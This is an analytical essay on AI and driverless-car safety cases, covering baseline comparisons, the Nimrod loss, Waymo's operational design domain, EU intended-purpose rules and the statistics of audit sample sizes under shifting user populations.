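For tasks without a correct answer, Lee and colleagues propose a reusable pattern for comparing a system with a baseline. Whoever writes the safety case chooses a comparator, such as the human process that the AI would replace, and checks that its tasks, data and setting match the AI system's. They compare the two on how consistent their answers are, how well they perform safety-relevant tasks, and how they hold up when people or other AI systems probe them for hidden faults. They then have to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. They also have to justify the comparator, because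 matching a bad process proves little. Many of the 112 studies rely on a baseline without reporting how well it had been tested.

Another of their patterns covers continual change. Its claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The evidence is that staff followed the change procedure, the new version does not perform significantly worse than the old one, safety indicators stay within limits declared in advance, and someone approved the revised case. This pattern goes beyond common practice, since at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

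Its comparison of versions can miss a real deterioration, because a small test seldom finds a significant difference. If the old version misses 2 of 200 emergencies and the new one misses 6 of 200, the measured rate has risen from 1% to 3%, passing the 2% threshold, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The baseline pattern is better here because it requires the provider to show that any deterioration is small.

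### A trial on government tenders

Lee and colleagues applied the baseline pattern to a pilot system for government tenders. Normally two people score each bid independently. The pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt and had no training on past decisions. On 200 synthetic bids, the AI and its human partner were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

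The trial suggests that GPT-4o's scores differed from people's scores no more than people's scores differed from each other. This agreement doesn't show that the scores were right, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. The claim in the safety case also covers safety and fairness, but the figures measure only inconsistency. The trial also used synthetic bids, whereas real companies that knew an AI would read their bids might start writing them to get a better score from it.

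The statistical evidence is also weak. The 2.8% figure is presumably an average over several scores per bid, since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which is not a whole number of bids. Lee and colleagues don't say what the percentage counts or give a confidence interval. If it stood for five or six inconsistent bids, the true rate could be as high as 5.2% or 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is above their limit of 5%.

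They also compare this 5% limit with the wrong quantity, the AI pair's own rate of inconsistency. Their pattern applies the limit to the difference between the two processes, which was −0.2 percentage points. If a difference of five points were allowed, the AI pair could be inconsistent 8% of the time, more than twice as often as two people, and still count as no worse. The case study shows how to fill in the pattern, but it is weak evidence about the tender system.

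### Nimrod and the objections to safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation of the loss, concluded that a careful one would have prevented it. His summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

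The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). A safety case argues why a system is safe, and people writing such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it. Hawkins lists this confirmation bias among Leveson's main objections, along with cases written only after the design is finished and cases that exist only as paperwork. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a case free of the bias. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also criticized safety work that assumes a system will stay the same throughout its life. This objection applies more strongly to a chatbot than to most of the machines she had in mind.

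Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support her claim. Wilkinson had helped to develop the British offshore rules, so he was defending his own work, but he accepted the point about confirmation bias. He proposed having a capable regulator challenge the case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser for roughly that purpose, but the arrangement failed because the adviser did not read the documents.

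Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and his co-authors at the University of York, where much of the method originated, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. They reject the idea that safety cases are always written at the end, and point out that the effect of any safety activity is hard to measure. Still, a company could have spent the money for a safety case on something else, such as more testing.

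Confidence in an argument is also hard to quantify. Suppose the provider thinks that each of the health assistant's five assumptions has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all five hold is 77% if they are independent, 95% if they can only fail together, and 75% if no two ever fail together. If the provider lowers each estimate to 90%, the possible range becomes 50% to 90%. The provider can choose almost any figure within these ranges, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

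A single false assumption can invalidate the safety case. Suppose A1 is wrong and the assistant misses 1.2% of emergencies among the clinics' patients but 6% among the insurers' customers, many of whom write in a second language. If the insurers' customers account for 30% of emergencies, the overall miss rate is 0.7 × 1.2% + 0.3 × 6%, or about 2.6%. The main claim is then false, even though all the evidence in the table is accurate. At these miss rates, the claim is false whenever the insurers' customers account for more than one sixth of emergencies.

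Hawkins answers the objection about bias by requiring people who write a safety case to look for challenges to each step of the argument before adding the next. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as records from real use with a 3% failure rate. An undercutting challenge is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, if the test conversations turned out to be in the model's training data, the count of 12 failures would still be correct, but it would no longer be a good guide to how the model handles new conversations.

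Engineers call a recorded reason for doubt a defeater. *Defeater Cards* proposes writing down why each defeater matters, what it assumes and how much it could weaken the argument. This is most useful when a safety case's authors dismiss a doubt, because a reviewer can then check their reasons and reopen the question if the users or the setting change. Authors can still fill the record with doubts that are easy to answer, which makes the case look stronger than it is.

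Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he called them invaluable when properly used, but again recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. After reviewing six British industries, Sujan (2016) similarly suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that they are acceptably safe. For the health assistant, this would mean asking the clinics' nurses what is missing from the table.

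### What an auditor can check mechanically

A clerk could have found the Nimrod's open hazards by going through a list. But the Ministry of Defence's own team later classified the fatal fire hazard as "tolerable", and a clerk looking for open hazards would then have missed it. Catching the error required someone to notice that fuel could collect next to a very hot pipe. The health assistant's safety case likewise has parts that a clerk could check against a list and parts that require someone to understand how harm could occur.

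| Part of the case | A clerk or a program can check | Somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Every listed hazard has a status and a responsible person | Whether the list leaves out a serious hazard |
| Test result | The log belongs to the May version and contains 12 failures | Whether the doctors' definition of an emergency is sensible |
| Similarity of users | The insurers' share of conversations is within a stated limit | Whether their customers differ from the clinics' patients in ways that matter |
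| Recorded doubts | Every doubt has an answer and a reason | Whether the answers are good and the worst doubts are there |

Software may take over more of the work of raising and assessing doubts about a safety case. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 doubts, or "defeaters", that an AI system raised about two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. People had already judged the quality of each doubt, and the paper adds an automated review. Such tools could help with large cases (the CERN one has 506 nodes), but a well-written doubt may still concern something that could never happen, and only someone who knows the machine can recognize that.

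Auditors who prefer mechanical checks can easily do only those. Haddon-Cave complained that safety case audits tended to examine the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector told an earlier British inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The provider could replace some judgements with measurements if it is willing to pay for them. It could test A1 by collecting emergency messages from insurers' customers and running them through the assistant, and check A4 by sending the model the same questions every day. A3 is harder to test because the provider's logs end when the conversation does. To learn whether a man with chest pain found a way to get to hospital, somebody would have to ask him or his family.

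## How the permitted conditions of use are defined and enforced

Most of the assumptions in the health assistant's safety case are about who uses it and where. Driverless car companies rely on similar assumptions, but they write many of them down as an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system should work. They then build the car to stop safely if conditions fall outside that domain. The provider of a system that accepts any text can also write down conditions, but enforcing them is much harder.

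### The domain of a driverless taxi

California's rules define an operational design domain by geographic area, type of road, range of speeds, weather, time of day and any other constraints. Waymo, which carries paying passengers in driverless cars, files the limits of its domain with the state in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026).

| Attribute | Waymo's limits in California |
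|---|---|
| Area | Parts of northern and southern California marked on a map |
| Roads | Every type that taxis and delivery vehicles can reach, including freeways, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road |
| Time | Day and night |

Most of these entries exclude almost nothing, so in practice the domain is limited mainly by a map and a rule about snow. An auditor can easily check whether a car stayed within the map's boundaries. The snow rule is harder to check because Waymo doesn't define "widespread" with a measurement. Waymo may also tighten the limits for some or all of its cars, such as at certain hours or in certain weather. The approved domain is therefore an outer limit, and an auditor needs Waymo's records to know which limits applied on a given night.

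European law treats the domain more formally. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the weather limits are part of a driverless system's type approval, and the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" when it reaches them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to support their systems with a safety case. The draft also emphasized defining the domain, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

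### From conditions to scenarios

Engineers can't test a car in every kind of rain and fog, so they first have to turn the permitted conditions into scenarios, which are sequences of events such as a car and a pedestrian approaching the same crossing. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, sets out a method for this.

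Under SACE, engineers first separate what the system does alone from what people do for it. For example, a robot that delivers parcels around an office may rely on staff to load it. The engineers then define the domain, derive the scenarios that could occur within it, and check both. Finally, they argue in the safety case that the domain and scenarios are complete enough to support safe operation.

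Choosing how finely to define the permitted conditions is difficult. If the office robot's domain merely includes "doors", the engineers may overlook that its laser sensor cannot detect a translucent one. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults, because the differences between them affect safety. But the number of combinations grows quickly with added detail. Ten attributes with four possible values each give about a million, and splitting every value in two gives more than a billion.

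Hawkins and colleagues recommend that experienced reviewers go through the scenarios, preferably with simulations, and that engineers compare the list with records from systems already in operation. They accept that no list can cover every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. Some scenarios inside the domain will therefore not be assessed, and some of those may be dangerous.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly and still fail to recognize a person carrying a large mirror. The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

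| | The car handles it safely | The car does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers keep evidence that it does | Developers improve the car or exclude the scenario from the domain |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, but nobody can take credit for it | Developers search for it with varied road driving and simulation |

Developers try to shrink the two unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Narrowing the domain removes even hazards that nobody has found, which testing and redesign cannot address. When Waymo excludes snow-covered roads, it excludes every danger of driving on them, including those its engineers have not imagined. This is the main safety benefit of an operational design domain, and it depends on the car staying out of the snow.

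### Recognizing the boundary

A car can compare its position with a map, but other limits are harder to sense. In one of SACE's examples, the domain sets a maximum intensity of rain, but the car's only rain sensor is the one that controls its wipers. The engineers therefore treat the wipers' switch to their rapid setting as the limit. This works because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the maximum, so the car reacts too early rather than too late. A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h and gusts up to 20 km/h might similarly treat a wind of 12 km/h as its limit. Such margins prevent the system from operating in some conditions that its domain permits.

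Sensors also age, and their readings arrive late. In rain close to the limit, a car could switch between "inside" and "outside" its permitted conditions every few seconds, so engineers may make it count as outside for a minimum time. Hawkins and colleagues want evidence for approaching and crossing the boundary in both directions. In each case, engineers have to consider that the car may recognize the approach or crossing too early, too late, by mistake or not at all.

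The right response depends on which limit the system has crossed. An underwater vehicle that has gone too deep can rise to a permitted depth, but a car that isn't allowed to drive in snow has no way to change the weather. Handing control to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that a driver needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, during which a car at 100 km/h travels almost a kilometre. Waymo's driverless cars have nobody to hand over to, so they must reach a "minimal risk condition" by themselves, for example by pulling over in a safe place.

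A snowstorm could bring every car in a city to the limit of its permitted conditions within minutes. Even if each one stopped safely, dozens of parked taxis might block the snowploughs. Withdrawing the cars before forecast snow arrives would be safer, and Waymo can do this because it may tighten its limits at any time.

### Extending the domain to San Diego and Denver

On 21 November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento, along with a new vehicle, the Ojai. The limits on roads, speed, weather and time did not change. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, oversees the passenger service. Waymo asked the commission to approve a revised Passenger Safety Plan in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The revisions included the new map and vehicle, a way for riders to adjust their drop-off point,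 and a tool for arranging a replacement ride after an interrupted trip.

Waymo says it completes a "thorough validation process" before starting driverless operation in any new area. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local differences and refines its software where necessary. This saves a lot of work, but the comparison finds only differences that appear during the drives, so it would probably miss a junction that floods every other winter.

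Waymo has since opened driverless rides in San Diego and Denver, which TNW describes as its first commercial city with real snow. Denver averages about 56 inches a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets less than five. Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow there. If they stop whenever snow settles, the company needs little new evidence about driving in snow but much more about recognizing it, because the cars will reach that limit far more often. If they drive in snow, a large part of the older evidence no longer applies. The table follows SACE's steps to outline the difference and is not Waymo's own list.

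| Evidence | San Diego, with familiar weather | Denver, with snow on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Map and local traffic law | Redo | Redo |
| Scenarios | Add local junctions and driving habits | Also add hidden lane markings, snowploughs and sliding cars |
| Detection of other road users | Check on local drives | Redo for falling snow and dirty sensors |
| Braking and steering | Keep for the same vehicle | Redo |
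| Recognition of the boundary | Redo for the edge of the map | Also redo for the new weather limit |
| Safe stop | Check where cars can pull over | Redo for roadsides covered by snow |

Braking distances show why results from dry roads do not apply to icy ones. At typical levels of grip, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake to a halt on dry asphalt and about 98 metres on ice. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only on the dry road. In ISO 21448's terms, the change in road surface alone has turned a known safe scenario into an unsafe one.

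Waymo's *Creating an All-Weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in varied snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. That is probably enough to learn how snow affects the sensors, but far too little to measure the rate of serious crashes, since human drivers typically go more than a million miles between crashes that cause serious injury. Evidence about winter driving also takes time to collect. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that moving to places with "profoundly different weather" has big implications for safety.

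It is difficult to work out which safety work to redo when the operating conditions change. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, proposes linking each element of the environment to the safety evidence that depends on it. If "dry road" changes to "icy road", software can then list the affected requirements and analyses. The institute sells this service, so its claim that no established methods exist may be partly marketing. The idea is sound, but the software can find only the links that engineers have recorded. A new vehicle adds more work. The Ojai has its own dimensions and brakes, so engineers must recheck some evidence that a new city alone would not affect.

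### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

For AI systems in general, EU law relies on the intended purpose defined in the AI Act rather than on an equivalent of Waymo's map. The intended purpose is the use for which a provider supplies a system, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, marketing and technical documentation are evidence of this purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably have expected.

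Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. SACE similarly requires engineers to consider what happens outside the domain. But the Act's definition of intended purpose does not involve a sensor to detect when a system has left that purpose or a mechanism to stop it safely, so a chatbot can move outside its intended purpose mid-sentence and continue answering.

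The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would make it difficult for a provider to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's examples, presentation or product positioning in effect promote the excluded use. Limits would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

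Suppose the health assistant's terms exclude emergencies, while its advertisements promise "a doctor's answer at three in the morning". The Act treats the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, and under the draft the terms would probably not keep the assistant out of that category. This also seems right for safety, because someone with chest pain will probably have seen the advertisement but not read the terms.

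The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out a different reading, in which users define a general-purpose system's purpose by deciding what to do with it. Under the draft, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on a provider's obligations, but a provider that advertises its system for everything could not pass all responsibility to its customers.

For AI inside regulated products, the Commission also considers what happens when the system fails. A program that adjusts a household gas appliance to save energy counts as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even though safety is not its purpose. An auditor of a chatbot could likewise ask which failures would hurt people, whatever the provider calls the product.

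The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are also still a draft. Slaughter and May, another law firm, reported that the consultation ran until 23 June 2026 and that adoption had no formal timetable, although the Commission planned to finish before the high-risk rules apply. The Commission had apparently not published a final version by early December.

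### Substitutes for a fixed domain

The most direct substitute is to narrow the product. The health assistant's provider could remove the text box and let people choose from 40 common complaints, each with a fixed set of questions. Auditors could then test every path. But the provider would lose users whose problem is not on the list, and would have little reason left to use a language model. Narrowing can also fail if free text remains anywhere. An assistant that only books appointments will still receive the message "crushing chest pain, anything free on Thursday?", and offering Thursday would be dangerous.

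A provider can keep the text box and block requests that fall outside the permitted uses. Suppose 500 of 10,000 weekly conversations are out of scope, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It lets through 50 out-of-scope conversations and blocks 190 legitimate ones, which make up 30% of all the conversations it blocks. If it also blocks 2% of emergencies, and its refusal does not mention urgent care, the filter alone uses up the assistant's whole 2% allowance, leaving none for errors in the model's answers.

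SACE's questions about boundaries apply to such a filter almost unchanged. The filter may react too late if a conversation starts with vitamins and reaches chest pain in the tenth message, so it has to check every message. A safety margin means refusing borderline questions, which frustrates users. The provider also needs an equivalent of a car's safe stop. A bare refusal could leave someone in danger, whereas one that tells people how to get emergency help at least covers the worst case. The comparison with cars fails when users try to get past the filter, because people rephrase a blocked question until it works, while the weather doesn't change to avoid detection.

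Auditing each deployment separately would account for the differences between the clinics' patients and the insurers' customers, but the work grows with the number of sites. If 40 websites each need 1,000 emergency conversations, and three doctors read every one, that makes 120,000 readings. A small clinic with five emergency conversations a week would need almost four years to collect its 1,000. The provider could reduce the work by reusing evidence wherever two sites match, as Fraunhofer IESE suggests for driving, but someone has to show that the sites match.

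According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), EU law will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment and to update the assessment if relevant circumstances change. The Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on the template they must use. The assessment may reveal that many of a clinic's patients write in a second language, but the clinic does not have to measure how often the assistant fails them.

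The remaining option is to build the domain from observed use. The provider takes a random sample of conversations, sorts them by kind of use, and has auditors assess the common and the dangerous kinds. This corrects the provider's guesses about its customers, much as field data correct a list of driving scenarios. But the provider can observe use only after people start using the system, so this method does not protect the earliest users. A closed trial reduces this problem if its participants resemble the later public. Reading health conversations also raises privacy concerns.

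Even a large sample can miss rare uses. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns an overdose, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The provider's own restrictions also affect records of use. When a filter blocks questions about drug doses, people learn not to ask them, or to disguise them. A use is not safe to permit just because people already do it, so somebody still has to decide, for each kind of use in the sample, whether to assess it, block it or accept the risk.

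None of these methods replaces a domain by itself. For the health assistant, observing use looks the most valuable because it can expose failures of the other methods, such as emergencies in the appointment tool or questions that get past the filter. It works best if the provider starts with a few clinics and adds others only after reviewing what people ask, much as Waymo adds cities.

### Whether an incomplete list is worth having

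A sceptic can object that this approach borrows terms from driving that don't fit conversation. Streets and weather vary within physical limits, but people can ask about anything, combine subjects, and change the meaning of a question with a remark made ten messages earlier, so any list of permitted conversations would be either too short to cover real use or too vague to check.

The usual reply is that an incomplete list still shows what nobody has assessed. If the provider tested the assistant on adults who describe their own symptoms in English, anyone can see that it did not test teenagers, Spanish speakers or parents asking about a baby. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients can demand another test or choose another product. Driving offers some support for this reply, because Waymo's operating domain has value even though nobody can list everything that happens on a San Francisco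 street.

The reply works less well for dangers inside the list. The entry "adults who describe their own symptoms in English" includes a woman whose heart attack causes nausea and jaw pain but no chest pain. If the test contained no such case, the list doesn't show the gap, because her conversation falls within an entry the auditors marked as assessed. ISO 21448 calls this an unknown unsafe scenario. Vague entries make such scenarios more likely, and a provider can make its list look complete by writing only "health questions".

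Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose the provider sorts 10,000 randomly chosen conversations into kinds of use, and 150 kinds occur exactly once. The chance that the next conversation belongs to an unseen kind is then about 150 in 10,000, or 1.5%. At a million conversations a year, roughly 15,000 would belong to kinds missing from the sample. The estimate assumes that users stay the same, and it depends on how finely the provider sorts the conversations. It also counts a harmless question about sunburn the same as one about an overdose.

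No list of assessed uses can cover open-ended conversation, as the objection says, but the list is still useful. Because it is incomplete, the provider should report what share of real conversations falls outside it, and the auditor's verdict should cover only those inside. For example, if a provider lists 12 assessed uses and reports that 30% of conversations fall outside them, a clinic can ask what those conversations are about before it puts the assistant on its website.

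## How much evidence an audit needs when the mix of users changes

Even for a use the audit covers, an auditor sees only a sample of conversations, and an unsafe assistant can pass by luck if the sample is small. The auditor has to collect enough conversations to make that unlikely, and then work out how well the verdict still holds once different people start using the assistant.

### From zero failures to a 2% limit

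Suppose the health assistant misses a share p of emergencies and each conversation is an independent trial. It handles one emergency correctly with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is exactly 2%, it has a 36% chance of getting through 50 emergencies without a failure, so a clean run of 50 proves little. The auditor wants a run so long that an assistant at the limit would manage it at most 5% of the time:

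(1 − 0.02)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

A run of 149 failure-free emergencies therefore supports the 2% limit at 95% confidence. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n cases without a failure support a limit of about 3/n. The 95% describes the test, not this particular assistant. It means that an assistant with a true failure rate of 2% or more would pass at most one time in 20.

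The 149-case test also rejects many good assistants. One that misses only 1% of emergencies has a 22% chance of passing. A larger sample lets the auditor tolerate some failures: one failure in 236 cases, two in 313 or 12 in 1,000. The test log in the assistant's safety case has 12 failures in 1,000 cases, so it only just passes. The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is 1.9%, and a thirteenth failure would have raised it above 2%. An assistant that misses 1% of emergencies would pass this larger test about four times in five. With 20 failures in 1,000, the measured rate would still be 2%, but the true rate would be about as likely to be above 2% as below it.

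### Kalra and Paddock's miles

Auditing for rare failures takes far more evidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a trial, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

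That is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, researchers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. More common outcomes are much easier to test. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough to support the claim that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

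By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but it still considered this too little for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Detecting such a large difference takes far fewer miles than the billions needed to detect a 20% improvement. But Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them by release would weaken the statistics, so the release on the road today accounts for only some of the total.

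On a mailing list for safety engineers, one member calculated from the RAND report that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show with 95% confidence that they match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers, which means a million miles in easy conditions would not be enough.

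Another objection is that Kalra and Paddock start from complete ignorance about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post to the same list, describes research on how much confidence driving adds to what engineers already had before the car went on the road. This seems more realistic, since nobody builds a driverless car without precautions. But the result then depends heavily on the initial confidence, and strong claims remain hard to prove.

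The same arithmetic applies to the health assistant if the criterion concerns deaths instead of missed advice. To verify a limit of one death per 10,000 emergency conversations, an audit would need about 30,000 such conversations without a death, and someone would have to find out what happened to the person in each one.

### The same assistant with different users

All these figures assume that the mix of cases stays the same. The overall failure rate is a weighted average, as in the earlier calculation for the clinics' patients and the insurers' customers. For any number of groups:

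overall rate = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂ + … + shareₖ × rateₖ

Suppose three groups write to the assistant in an emergency, and we know the assistant's true failure rate for each group. Only the groups' shares change between May and November.

| Who writes | Failure rate | Share in May | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients writing in their first language | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Patients writing in a second language | 4% | 15% | 35% |
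| Carers writing about someone else | 6% | 5% | 15% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **1.7%** | **2.8%** |

In May the sum is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7%, so the assistant passes. In November it is 0.5 + 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.8%, so it fails, although the software hasn't changed and no group gets worse advice. If the shares move steadily from one mix to the other, the assistant crosses the limit when the share of emergencies from patients writing in their first language falls to about 72%.

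These are shares of emergency conversations. If older people have more emergencies, they may make up 5% of users but 20% of emergency conversations, and ordinary visitor statistics won't show this.

Waymo's data contain a real example of the same effect. Its human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 3.77 per million miles. This is an average across cities, including San Francisco at 6.71 and Phoenix at 1.95, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each. If Waymo moved half its San Francisco miles to Phoenix, the benchmark would fall to about 3.05 without any change in how people drive. Waymo also adjusts for where it drives most within each city, because crash rates differ within cities too.

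The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The Austin figure rests on about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate across the four cities, people would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a single crash could decide whether Waymo looked better or worse than people. Waymo's own later figures for Austin, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Injury crashes are a different measure, but these figures suggest that the 4% was mostly noise.

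### Reporting by group and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to publish the result for each group. Suppose the auditor tested 1,000 emergencies in May's proportions and happened to find exactly the expected number of failures.

| Group | Cases | Failures | Measured rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Second language | 150 | 6 | 4% | 7.7% |
| Carers | 50 | 3 | 6% | 14.8% |
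| All | 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% | 2.5% |

A clinic whose patients mostly write in a second language can see that the overall figure doesn't apply to it. The last column also shows that the test establishes little about the small groups, and supports a claim at the 2% limit only for patients writing in their first language. The provider needs at least 149 cases from each group it wants to make a claim about. To get 149 carers from a random sample in May, the auditor would need almost 3,000 emergencies.

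With results by group, an auditor can estimate the failure rate in a new population without new tests. Each case gets a weight equal to its group's share in the new population divided by its share in the sample:

weight = new share / share in the sample

The November estimate gives each case from a patient writing in their first language a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, each case from a patient writing in a second language a weight of 2.33, and each case from a carer a weight of 3. The weighted failures add up to 5 + 14 + 9 = 28 in 1,000, so the estimated failure rate is 2.8%.

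The estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 November conversations, because a few cases now carry much of the weight. Survey statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,579, or about 633. It would be only 186 in a population where half the emergencies come from carers and 30% from patients writing in their first language. The formula overstates the effective sample size in this example because it ignores that the groups with large weights fail more often. With that included, the 1,000 conversations give an effective sample size of about 455, and the estimate of 2.8% has a 95% interval from roughly 1.3% to 4.3%. The auditor has good reason to test again but hasn't shown that the assistant fails.

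*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies the same weights to audits that use data collected for another purpose. Its bound on the time needed to detect unfairness grows roughly with the square of the largest weight. An auditor who doesn't know the population's exact composition can use estimated shares if they can say how wrong the estimates might be, but the test will be slower.

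Reweighting works only if each group's failure rate is the same in the new population as in the sample. If May's second-language patients mostly spoke Spanish and November's mostly speak Vietnamese, the 4% failure rate may no longer hold. Reweighting also can't help with a group that is missing from the sample, because there are no cases to reweight.

### A limit for the worst-off group

An auditor who doesn't trust any forecast of the mix can require at most 2% in every group. An average can't exceed its largest component, so an assistant that meets this criterion passes with any mix of those groups. The example assistant fails the criterion in both months.

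A compromise is to limit the mix of users as well. Suppose the provider states that patients writing in their first language will account for at least 75% of emergencies and carers for at most 8%. The worst permitted mix is then 75% first-language patients, 8% carers and 17% from the remaining group, which gives a failure rate of 1.91%. The verdict covers every mix within these limits but no longer applies if the mix moves outside them.

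Both approaches depend on the choice of groups, and the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Six languages, four age bands and three kinds of website make 72 groups. At 149 failure-free cases per group, the auditor needs 10,728 emergencies. To have a 90% chance of handling them all without a failure, the assistant would need a true failure rate of about one in 100,000. Allowing some failures makes the test fairer but requires more cases. If a group accounts for one emergency in 1,000, an assistant that handles 50,000 emergencies a year would take three years to produce that group's 149 cases.

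In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) start from the hypothesis that the system meets a performance threshold for every group above a minimum size. The auditor then searches for a group where it falls short, using earlier results to choose each new case, so not every cell has to be filled. Practitioners already work in a similar way, often with only 10 to 50 test cases. In some of the paper's experiments, as few as 20 observations were enough for a statistically sound conclusion.

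An auditor can find a bad group from a small number of cases because even a few failures would be very unlikely in a good group. If a group's true failure rate is 2%, three or more failures in 20 cases would happen less than 1% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues show that failing to find a bad group certifies the system only if the auditor's method would eventually find any bad group that exists, and only as the number of cases grows without limit. A pass from a weak auditor therefore certifies little. The search also can't be used to estimate the average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately picked difficult cases.

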